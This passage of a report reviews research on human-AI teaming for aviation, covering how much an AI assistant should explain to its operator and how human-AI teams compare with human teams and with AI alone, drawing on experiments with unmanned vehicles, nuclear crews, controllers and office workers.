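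EASA leaves open whether the crew must acknowledge the undercarriage message. A reasonable rule would require an acknowledgement whenever the pilot could not safely reverse the action in the time remaining, and accept silence otherwise. The assistant could then extend the first stage of flaps at 5,000 feet without a reply, but would need one before changing the setting at 500 feet. If the pilot were too busy to answer, however, the aircraft would not be ready to land. The designers would therefore have to specify what the assistant does when no answer comes, such as repeating the message once and then advising a go-around.

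## Does more feedback help the operator?

The landing assistant in the previous section sends its pilot eight messages in 54 seconds, and the pilot might manage better with four. Researchers have tested such choices under the term *transparency*, which means how much an interface shows about what the AI is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Each addition gives the operator more information for judging the AI, but also more to read while flying.

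### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed the model that most influenced these experiments. Its three levels follow the three parts of situation awareness. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used the model to design their displays.

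| Level | What the operator learns | A display from research on unmanned vehicles | The landing assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The AI's state, goal and proposed action | A dashed line on a map for a proposed route, which turns solid when the operator confirms it | "Flaps 3 in 10 seconds" |
| 2 | The reasons and constraints | Larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner | "Speed 165, limit 185" |
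| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | Solid blocks for the fuel or power a plan will use, and half-transparent blocks for what it might use | "Landing speed 140, up to 150 in gusts" |

A display does not need to show all three levels. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. This might suit a pilot near the ground, but all the experimenters in the review added information cumulatively, so we can learn little from their results about the effect of leaving out the reasons.

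Chen and colleagues did not expect transparency to make people trust an AI more, because trust should fall if a display reveals that the AI is unreliable. The aim is for operators to accept the AI's correct proposals and reject its wrong ones, so experimenters count *correct acceptances* and *correct rejections* separately. An operator who accepts everything gets a perfect score for correct acceptances and zero for correct rejections.

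Uncertainty is hard to display because people misread probabilities. A rise in the chance of success from 95% to 99% looks small, although it cuts the chance of failure from 5% to 1%. Chen and colleagues found the research on how to display uncertainty unclear, but leaned towards ranges and graphics over numbers alone. They cited an air traffic experiment by Bass and colleagues (2013) in which a picture of the uncertainty worked better than a single probability.

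### Managing several unmanned vehicles

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) provides the clearest support for the model. Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an AI system recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

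The first display showed only the basic plan. The second added the AI's reasons, in text and in a wheel whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third also showed uncertainty, through transparent wedges and icons, and in sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed".

| Display | Accepted Plan A when it was right | Rejected Plan A when it was wrong | Right decisions overall |
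|---|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The first two columns of figures are derived from results in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department. The last column is their average, weighted for the five missions in which Plan A was right and the three in which it was wrong. Someone who accepted Plan A every time would have been right in 62.5% of missions, and participants with the basic display did only slightly better.

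The reasons helped whether the plan was right or wrong. Information about uncertainty made almost no difference when Plan A was right, but it raised correct rejections by 14 percentage points when the plan was wrong. These gains are large, and workload and response time did not increase. However, an AI that is wrong three times in eight also keeps people suspicious. A pilot whose landing assistant errs once in 100,000 approaches might stop reading its reasons long before its first error.

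Adding detail to feedback can also remove its benefit. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016) in which an AI recommended route changes for a convoy. Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the AI gave a reason, such as dense fog. When the message also gave the time of the fog report, the improvement disappeared. Participants seem to have been unsure how to interpret the time, although it should have helped them judge whether the report was out of date.

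Users' opinions are a poor guide to how much detail to show. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) tested another vehicle interface, and displaying uncertainty appeared to lower its usability ratings while performance improved. A manufacturer that chose the display pilots preferred could therefore end up with worse performance.

### Nuclear plant crews

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. The first two covered automation that works on single components, such as controllers and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Next to the component concerned, the transparent displays showed what the automation was doing. With these displays, crews responded faster to disturbances, detected more deviations and found the work less demanding.

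In the second experiment, operators rated their situation awareness higher when spoken messages gave both the failed equipment and the cause than when they gave only the failure. For the landing assistant, this would favour "Flaps stopped, left and right out of step" over "Flaps stopped", at least when the pilot has time to use the information about the cause.

In the third experiment, the automation carried out whole procedures, including starting up a cold plant. Crews in the transparent condition had extra screens that listed the automation's past, current and upcoming actions. Their situation awareness, workload and success in reaching the plant's goals were no better than without the screens. They also detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked plant information less.

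Of the three experiments, this one is closest to Level 2A, because the system carried out a sequence of actions while people supervised it. Skraaning and Jamieson warn against assuming that the benefits of transparency extend to such automation. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, that the crews had to monitor both the plant and the system and that the separate screens drew their attention. The experiment differed from the first two in both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, so it cannot show which difference mattered more. Designers could avoid the problem by putting the flap message beside the flap gauge if the separate screens caused it, but no display would fully solve it if the cause was having two things to monitor.

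### Matching a controller's own style

Researchers in the EU-funded MAHALO project tested transparency together with *strategic conformance*, which is how closely an AI's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. One air traffic controller might keep two aircraft apart by turning the first, while another might change the altitude of the second. A controller may need less explanation when the AI's solution is familiar.

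*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* calls an AI "peculiar" if it makes a strange choice for reasons the controller can see, and "confusing" if it makes the right choice for hidden reasons.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes a study of 35 working controllers in two EU countries. The researchers first recorded how each controller solved conflicts between aircraft and used the recordings to train the AI. In the main experiment, the AI proposed solutions that followed the controller's own style, followed the group's average style, or were optimised without regard to style. It displayed them as a basic vector, an enhanced diagram, or a diagram with text. CORDIS reports that the researchers measured acceptance, agreement and workload, among other measures.

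CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that workload did not rise. The controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its solutions without inspecting them first. Their reluctance would slow the work, but a regulator would want it from someone whose job includes checking the AI.

An AI trained on one controller's habits will probably repeat some of that controller's mistakes, a drawback that acceptance scores don't measure. This enlarges the shared blind spot in the earlier cross-check arithmetic. Van de Merwe and colleagues note that people seem to accept proposals more often, and respond to them faster, when the proposals match their own style. This saves time if the proposal is right, but makes a shared mistake more likely to go through.

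### Performance, awareness, workload and trust

Van de Merwe and colleagues grouped the 17 experiments by the participants' task. When people judged an AI's proposals, transparency generally improved their decisions without adding workload. When they supervised an AI and could intervene, transparency also tended to improve situation awareness and performance, with the third nuclear experiment as the main exception. When they only monitored the AI, the effects were unclear, partly because there was little performance to measure.

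| Outcome | How researchers measure it | Usual effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Correct decisions, response times, deviations detected | Often better decisions; mixed effects on speed |
| Situation awareness | Questions during a pause in the simulation, or self-ratings | Better or unchanged |
| Workload | Ratings, eye movements, performance on a second task | Mostly unchanged, sometimes lower, occasionally higher |
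| Trust matched to reliability | Whether people accept right advice and refuse wrong advice | Better in some experiments, unchanged in others |

Improving one of these outcomes does not guarantee improving the others, and only five of the 17 experiments measured performance, situation awareness and workload together. Results also depend on how an outcome is measured. In one experiment, transparency improved people's answers to questions about the situation but not their ratings of their own awareness, which may reflect confidence more than knowledge.

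Trust ratings are especially easy to misread, because an increase in trust is not enough to show that a display makes supervision safer. Mercado's participants said they trusted the AI's decisions more with the third display than with the first, although the AI was wrong equally often with both. They also rejected more of its wrong plans with the third display, so their behaviour matched its reliability better. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) found higher trust in one group but no difference in situation awareness or workload.

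Transparency can also reduce checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people with more transparent advice decided faster and verified it less, but their decisions were no more accurate. In one experiment in van de Merwe's review, airline pilots assessing proposed diversion airports also verified less. Less checking is efficient if the display already contains everything the pilot needs to check, but dangerous if the display and the AI depend on the same faulty sensor.

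Some newer evidence from professionals is favourable. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings, shown at four levels of transparency. Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. However, they only had to interpret the information, which is easier than doing so while also handling the ship.

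The evidence for the three-level model is weaker than the evidence that showing reasons helps. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found that designers had put similar information at different levels, and that results for situation awareness were sparse and weak. They judged the evidence insufficient to validate the model. *Explain yourself*, a project description from Linköping University, also points to a shortage of findings and of practical guidance for designers. The model is still a convenient checklist of what a display might contain, but it does not prove that three levels are better than two.

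### Explanations that make wrong advice persuasive

Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of product reviews and answer questions from a law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

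In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. As with earlier systems, explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they can also justify a wrong answer fluently, with fewer contradictions to help people notice the mistake.

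These results seem to conflict with Mercado's, where the AI's reasons helped people reject wrong plans. One likely difference is that Mercado's participants could compare those reasons with information the AI had not used, while Bansal's often had little but their own judgement to set against the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a related idea with mazes. People relied less on the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze.

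A useful explanation gives the operator something to check. A pilot can check "Speed 165, limit 185" against the airspeed indicator, but has to take the AI's word for "Conditions are suitable for flaps 3". The second kind of explanation could be more harmful than none.

### How much to report

The landing assistant should display its next action and the few facts that would lead a pilot to refuse it. It should show further details, such as the age of a wind report, only if the pilot knows what to do about them. An old report could instead trigger a plain message: "Wind data 20 minutes old. Confirm with tower."

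Some automation can work without giving the operator feedback. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control in cars, which corrects a skid without informing the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also worked without informing the pilots, and the aircraft's crashes show that leaving out feedback is reasonable only if the operator will not have to correct the automation, even when one of its sensors fails.

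The evidence gives little reason to let each pilot choose the amount of detail. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who chose their own level of transparency used automation no more accurately than people given a fixed level. EASA's objective on adjustable explanations may still be worthwhile for comfort or acceptance, but a well-tested fixed setting would be simpler to certify and teach.

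### When to report it

Operators can be given some of the explanation before the flight. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, used a simplified ship-collision task with an imperfect decision aid. People followed the aid more and performed better when the instructions explained which features of the situation it used. In a second experiment, displaying a confidence estimate with each recommendation did not help. Mercado's uncertainty messages may have worked better because they identified what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed, whereas a confidence figure does not show the operator what to check.

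Adding detail to a message cannot make up for sending it late. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice about unmanned vehicles. Higher transparency made them more accurate but did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit. The landing assistant's ten-second notice is shorter than both limits, although choosing a flap setting is simpler than choosing a vehicle for a mission. If pilots miss too many wrong settings in a simulator, designers should lengthen the notice before adding detail to the message.

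The National Academies point out that transparency helps only once a person's attention is on the AI. If a flap jams, the system therefore needs to interrupt the pilot with an alert and then explain the jam.

### Which sense to use

The experiments provide much less evidence on whether to use sight, hearing or touch, because most of them changed what people saw on a screen. The nuclear plant experiment showed that spoken messages can help, but Skraaning and Jamieson varied the content of the messages and did not compare hearing them with reading them. In another experiment in van de Merwe's review, people supervising a robot reported more workload with higher transparency, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text.

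A pilot can hear speech while looking out of the window, but it competes with the radio and is gone once spoken. Text stays on the display, but the pilot has to look at it. This is consistent with the earlier suggestion that the landing assistant should speak only its intentions and exceptions. Pilots already receive some warnings by touch, such as the shaking control column that warns of a stall on many airliners. A flap lever that moved when the AI changed the setting would also use touch, and would restore a cue that automation removed.

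### What nobody has tested with professional operators

Only four of the 17 experiments in van de Merwe's review used people with relevant expertise, and two of those used car drivers. The other two used nuclear operators and airline pilots, but the pilots worked as ground staff reviewing diversion plans. The MAHALO controllers and the ship's navigators were also experts, but their tasks were judging proposals and interpreting displays. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes simulations with licensed pilots and controllers, using HAIKU prototypes at an early stage of design.

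None of these experiments had an airline pilot fly an approach while an AI configured the aircraft, so they don't show whether the pilot would catch more wrong settings with the complete log or a shorter one, with ten seconds' notice or twenty, or with a spoken message, a written one or a moving lever. The experiments also lasted only hours or days. A realistic test would need to introduce an error after crews had used the assistant for months without seeing one.

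## Do human-AI teams perform as well as human teams?

To find out whether an AI system could take over a colleague's share of the work, researchers have to compare a human-AI team with an all-human team on the same task. Few studies have done this. Experiments on transparency, for example, compare different displays while the team stays the same. In the few direct comparisons, human-AI teams have mostly matched or beaten all-human teams on the main score, though they sometimes coordinated less well. None of these comparisons used airline crews or air traffic controllers.

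### Three baselines

Suppose one person scores 70 on a task, an AI system alone scores 85, and the two together score 80. The combination beats the person by ten points, which researchers call *human augmentation*. It scores five points below the AI, so it lacks *human-AI synergy*, which means doing better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Neither result shows how the combination compares with two people. Replacing one of two people with the AI would improve the team if the two people would score 75, but make it worse if they would score 84.

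Each baseline suits a different decision. A hospital that wants to give a lone radiologist an AI assistant should compare the radiologist's work with and without it. A company that wants to know whether a task still needs a person should compare the human-AI team with the AI alone. At Level 2, the AI cannot work alone because EASA requires an operator to oversee it. An airline that wants to replace a first officer with an AI system should compare the human-AI team with an all-human team. NASA's absent-pilot experiment could not provide that comparison because it included no AI.

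### An artificial pilot in a team of three

In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) put an AI system into a crew that photographed ground targets with a simulated unmanned aircraft. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes the same experiment more fully. Each crew had a navigator, a pilot and a photographer, who communicated only by typed messages. For every target, the navigator told the pilot the destination and the limits on speed and altitude. The pilot and photographer then agreed on a speed and altitude for the picture, and the photographer told the others whether it had come out well. The team could miss a picture if a message arrived late.

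Thirty teams each flew five missions of up to 40 minutes. The pilot was the AI in ten teams, a student as new to the task as the rest of the crew in another ten, and one of the experimenters in the last ten. The experimenter knew the task well and followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. The other two crew members were always students.

The AI was a cognitive model that predated large language models. Its developers built it in ACT-R, a software framework that psychologists use to simulate human memory, attention and action, and gave it about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words.

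| Average | AI pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's individual score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates between team members | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

Teams with an AI pilot and teams with a novice pilot did not differ significantly in mission score, so McNeese and colleagues concluded that they performed equally well on the mission as a whole. But with only ten teams of each kind, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction. Teams with an AI pilot were significantly less efficient at each target, and teams with the expert pilot did better than both.

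Working with people was much harder for the AI pilot than working with predictable partners. Its individual score averaged 889 in 120 test runs with simple software agents in the other seats, well above the novices in the experiment, but 608 with human partners. Its scores with human partners also varied about three times as much as the novices' did.

Technical failures probably explain part of this drop. In four of the 50 missions, the AI stopped interacting even when its human partners sent clear and timely messages. Cooke and colleagues treated the scores for those missions as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This is a reasonable way to study coordination when the software works, but it leaves out the failure that would matter most on a real flight deck, where an unresponsive pilot is an emergency.

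### Who volunteered information

Researchers who study these teams distinguish between *pushing* information (sending it before anyone asks) and *pulling* it (asking for it). *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) treats pushing as a sign of anticipation, because the sender has worked out what a teammate will need. For example, a navigator who sends the next target's altitude limit early saves the pilot from asking for it.

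Teams with an AI pilot exchanged the fewest status updates, as the table shows, and repeated their requests more often. They also changed less with practice. In teams with a novice pilot, questions about what others were doing fell from an average of 14.2 in the first mission to 7.4 in the fifth, which suggests that members were learning each other's needs. In teams with an AI pilot, the average barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.8.

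Cooke and colleagues describe the teams with an AI pilot as requesting information ("pulling") more than they volunteered it ("pushing"). Their counts support this only in part, because these teams made fewer requests than the others in both the first and last missions. There is better support for the findings that these teams volunteered less information and that their communication habits did not develop.

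The experimenters also introduced surprises, such as a new target mid-mission. The odds of handling one successfully were about four times as high for the expert's teams as for those with a novice pilot. Teams with an AI pilot handled fewer surprises than the novices' teams, but the difference could have been due to chance. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review of research on remote ship operation and related fields, reports that human-AI teams coordinate worse than all-human teams when something unexpected happens and find it harder to reorganise. It bases this on research with remotely piloted aircraft, so it adds little independent support.

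The human members did some of the AI's share of the coordination. Cooke and colleagues gave them message templates and asked them to write full sentences, avoid abbreviations and put everything about a target into one message. The researchers also warned them in the instructions that the AI pilot probably would not recognise "haere" as a misspelling of the target "H-area". The scores therefore come from people who had learned to adapt their messages to the AI.

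What people believe about their partner can also change how they behave. In an earlier experiment, Cooke and colleagues told half of the teams that their pilot was synthetic, although every pilot was human. Navigators and photographers who believed this gave the pilot more suggestions, liked working with the pilot more and reported less workload in later missions. An AI that behaved exactly like a human pilot might therefore still change the team if the others knew it was an AI.

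The expert's teams did well partly because the expert flew better, so their results do not isolate the effect of good communication. But two of the three people in those teams were beginners, and one member's well-timed messages seem to have helped the whole team. This suggests that designers should put as much effort into which messages an AI pilot sends, and when, as into how well it flies.

### An AI that never spoke

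A later experiment, *Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021), had almost the opposite result. It used a game in which three players manage a city's police, fire and hazardous-materials services. An overturned tanker, for example, needs a police car, a fire engine and a chemical truck. Teams scored points for sending the right vehicles quickly, and some events required them in a particular order.

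Sixty people recruited online formed ten all-human teams, ten teams of two people and one AI, and ten teams of one person and two AIs. Another ten teams consisted entirely of AIs. The AI had learned to play through reinforcement learning in 200,000 simulated rounds of the game. It could play all three roles, but it sent no messages.

The all-AI teams scored highest. The mixed teams came next, with no significant difference between teams with one AI and teams with two, and the all-human teams came last. The human players nevertheless felt they shared much less understanding with an AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, their ratings of shared knowledge, trust and interaction averaged 75 in all-human teams and about 44 in mixed teams, which is roughly 41% lower, although the paper's abstract gives the difference as 58%.

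In the statistical analysis, higher ratings of shared understanding were associated with lower scores. The all-human teams had both the highest ratings and the lowest scores. The most likely reason for their low scores is that they had read a training page and watched some short videos, while the AI had practised 200,000 times. The association therefore does not show that understanding one's teammates is harmful.

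Players in the game could also often coordinate without communicating, because the screen showed everyone each event, the vehicles it needed and which had arrived. In the aircraft simulator, each team member held information that the others lacked. A flight deck has elements of both, because two pilots see the same instruments but not each other's intentions. An AI may need to communicate little if its actions are all visible and follow from a shared display, but it needs to communicate more when it changes a plan for reasons the operator cannot see.

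### Combinations compared with the better partner

The most widely drawn conclusion about human-AI performance comes from comparing human-AI combinations with people or AI alone, rather than with human teams. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. For each result, the paper compared the combination with whichever had done better alone.

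The experiments used different scales, so the analysis converts each difference into Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

Here *M*₁ is the combination's average score, *M*₂ is the average score of the stronger party alone, *s* is the pooled standard deviation of the two groups' scores, and *J* is a correction slightly below 1 that removes a bias in small samples. A positive *g* means the combination did better.

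On average, human-AI combinations did worse than the stronger of the human or the AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical result from a combination would beat about 41% of the results from the stronger one, where 50% would mean equal performance. The same combinations did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

| Kind of result | Average *g* against the better of the two | 95% confidence interval |
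|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| People better than the AI when alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than people when alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

Human-AI combinations did significantly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks. However, only 34 results covered creation tasks, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is more natural to divide, with a person supplying the idea and the AI doing the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the complete decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

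Relative ability made the largest difference. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. People alone identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73% and the combination with 69%. For classifying pictures of birds, accuracy was 81% for people alone, 73% for the AI and 90% for the combination. People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI is wrong, whereas people who are worse than the AI overrule it when it is right.

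This result does not settle whether a human-AI team can match a human team, because none of the comparisons behind the −0.23 tested the human-AI combination against two or more people working together. A pilot working with an AI could do worse than the AI alone but either better or worse than two pilots. The baseline is also demanding in practice, because researchers learn from the experiment whether the human or the AI performs better alone, while a manager has to choose between them beforehand.

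The analysis also mostly covers AI systems that give advice. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which EASA would class as assistance. Only three experiments divided subtasks between the person and the AI in advance, as in Level 2A cooperation. Their average *g* was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the effect is positive or negative.

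### The 2026 update

In October 2026 the same researchers released a new analysis covering only generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read the experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

Human-AI combinations again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on much less evidence, because only 171 of the results included the AI alone. The researchers had suggested in 2024 that generative AI might be a promising way to achieve synergy, but so far it has not produced any on average.

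Human-AI combinations did better against both baselines when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is encouraging for Level 2A. The experiments also differed in other ways, so this correlation does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement. But it fits the earlier suspicion that people and AI waste effort and add errors when both do the whole job and one then overrules the other.

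The 2026 analysis may also contain errors, because Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work. A second AI from a different model family did largely agree with the first. In both analyses, results varied enormously between experiments, so neither average is a good forecast for a particular system.

### Product ideas at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) directly compares human teams with people using AI for office work. It analyses the work of 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, who each attended a one-day workshop between May and July 2024. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on GPT-4. Each pair consisted of a research specialist and a commercial specialist, who worked together over a video call. Participants proposed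 a solution to a real problem in their own business unit, and expert judges rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

| Who did the work | Average quality, compared with one person alone | Proposals in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person | – | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

*Quality is in standard deviations. The percentages are estimates before adjustment for participants' backgrounds.*

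One person with AI did at least as well on average as two people without it. Researchers working without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff market-oriented ones, but the two groups' proposals became hard to tell apart when they used AI. AI therefore replaces part of what a colleague from another department contributes. Participants who used AI also reported more enthusiasm and less frustration than those who worked alone without it.

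The second person still seems to have helped. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a top proposal, although their lead over pairs without AI could be due to chance. Pairs without AI were best at judging their own work. Participants wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people who used AI.

This difference matters for cross-checking, because choosing between ideas means finding fault with most of them. *The Cybernetic Teammate* suggests that the AI may have affirmed people's ideas where a colleague would have objected. Another possible explanation is that participants didn't ask the AI to help them choose. The AI's better ideas outweighed the poorer choices in this experiment, but in a cockpit, being willing to object is a large part of the second pilot's job.

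The quality ratings also call for some caution, because judges may have given some credit for length and polish. Proposals written with AI were more than twice as long, and many participants took over three-quarters of their final text from the AI's output.

### Advertisements made by pairs

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, gave the AI more freedom to act. In the analysis they updated in October 2026, 2,234 people spent 40 minutes making online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with another person or with an AI agent based on GPT-4o. Partners worked in a shared window, where the AI could write and edit text, choose or generate pictures and send messages, but only a person could submit an advertisement.

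People with an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people in human pairs, but a human pair has two workers. If each of them makes four advertisements, the pair makes eight, while a person with an AI makes six. The human-AI team was therefore more productive for its labour cost but produced about a quarter less in total. Output per worker would matter to a company that pays by the hour, but it is the wrong measure for a crew that has to complete one landing safely.

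Judges rated the human-AI teams' text higher than the human teams' text, but rated their pictures lower. The human-AI teams' text was also more alike. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social media platform X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how often viewers clicked, what a click cost or how long people read the report.

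People with an AI partner sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner but made 73% fewer edits to the text. The AI did 58% of the writing, compared with 50% for a partner in a human pair. More of the messages people sent to an AI concerned the content or organisation of the work, and fewer were friendly remarks such as "No worries, take your time." Participants were not told until the end whether their partner was a human or an AI, but 94.5% of those with an AI had worked it out.

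Friendly messages were associated with higher output in human pairs and lower output in human-AI teams. Ju and Aral did not assign communication styles at random, so less able participants may have chatted more with the AI. The shift from writing to giving instructions is better established, because they did assign partners at random. Pilots make a similar shift when they stop setting the flaps themselves and supervise a system that sets them.

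The experiment did not test people working alone, so some of the gain per worker may come from not having to agree with another person rather than from the AI's contribution.

### Trials with professionals

Several recent trials used trained operators, but their published results mostly don't compare human-AI teams with human teams. In the US Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, AI systems and people drew up courses of action (plans for responding to a military situation). According to the Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The AI systems took less than a minute, and 97% of the plans from the best of them were viable.

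This compares the best machine's output with typical human output, not a mixed team with a human one. The officer in charge, John Ohlund, said the comparison had plenty of caveats (Breaking Defense, 2026). He also said that his team had seen no invented information in the AI's output, whereas planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests had made subtle errors. In May 2026 the Air Force held another wargame in Las Vegas, and DefenseScoop reported that AI tools could significantly improve command and control. Operators there gave developers immediate feedback, which is useful for improving software but is not a controlled comparison.

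In air traffic control, some researchers are asking whether an AI can meet the standard expected of a person. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) adapts the regulated basic course for trainee controllers into a "Machine Basic Training", in which human instructors judge the AI's work, on the grounds that good controlling is hard to reduce to numbers. Passing the course would show that the AI can do the job, as a licence does for a person, but not how well it works with a colleague.

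Britain's Project Bluebird comes closer to teamwork. Aerospace America describes trials in which an AI agent handled recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet over London while human controllers handled the layer above. The controllers then commented on the AI's performance. Aircraft climb and descend between such layers, so the two sides depend on each other. To measure the AI's effect on the team, the researchers would also need to run the same traffic with a person controlling the lower layer.

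The German Aerospace Center's digital controller works in a team with people, but its developers compared the team with the sector's traffic limit, not with two people handling the same traffic. Silicon Saxony's *AI Opens Up New Possibilities for Air Traffic Control and the Cockpit* (2026) reports that the four-year project behind the controller has produced recommendations for introducing AI in aviation. Bonelli reports that operational efficiency was slightly better in the trial of the CODA assistant, with no measurable effect on the amount of traffic handled, though he expects capacity to rise.

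*Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (Hickman, 2026) describes an AI aid for emergencies that test pilots tried in a simulator and aboard a Learjet. It quickly finds relevant information for the pilot, like a more advanced search function. Because it only assists the pilot, even a very good result would not show that an AI could do a second pilot's job.

### What more capable AI would change

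AI has improved greatly since most of these experiments. The cognitive model in the aircraft simulator struggled with abbreviations and spelling mistakes that a current language model would handle easily. The poor pictures in Ju and Aral's experiment and the quality of the ideas at Procter & Gamble also depended on the models available in 2024. These three results are the least likely to hold for a system built today.

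Better AI could also help human-AI teams overtake human teams without producing synergy. In the example at the start of this section, the AI alone scored 85 and the combination scored 80, behind the stronger human pair's 84. Suppose that a new model scores 95 alone and 88 with the same person. The combination now trails the AI by seven points instead of five, but it beats the human pair by four. So a larger loss relative to the AI alone would not mean that human-AI teams were getting worse. The larger loss in the 2026 meta-analysis may partly reflect stronger AI, although the two estimates overlap and come from different experiments.

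Coordination will not necessarily improve at the same rate. Newer models are better at estimating what a teammate needs, which helps them volunteer information at the right moment, but designers still have to build the system to do so. GPT-4o could already write fluently in 2024, yet Ju and Aral had to add instructions to reflect on the state of the collaboration, partly because the agent otherwise sent the same message repeatedly. Their software also prompted the agent every ten seconds to decide whether to act. An AI partner that spoke up on a fixed timer could interrupt a pilot at a bad moment unless its designers had planned for this.

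Some of the findings are about how people behave, and these effects may persist or grow stronger with a better model. Crews behaved differently when they merely believed that the pilot was synthetic. People at Procter & Gamble became worse at picking their best idea while their ideas improved. If people delegate more to a more capable AI, they may also object less often when it is wrong.

The human teams in these experiments were weak by aviation's standards. Most consisted of strangers with little or no practice at the task, and even the professionals at Procter & Gamble worked in newly formed pairs. Airlines train crews to exchange information at the right time and to challenge each other. The expert pilot in the aircraft simulator worked more like such a crew member, and that pilot's teams scored about 100 points more than the teams with an AI pilot. For an airline, this gap is more relevant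 than the AI teams' tie with the novices, although a modern AI might narrow it.

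## Is "teammate" the right way to think of the AI?

The AI pilot in the simulator study from the previous section had a crew member's seat and duties, but its human partners had to adapt their messages to it. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a system a teammate or a tool. The choice of word can affect what designers build and what operators expect.

### The case for the team model

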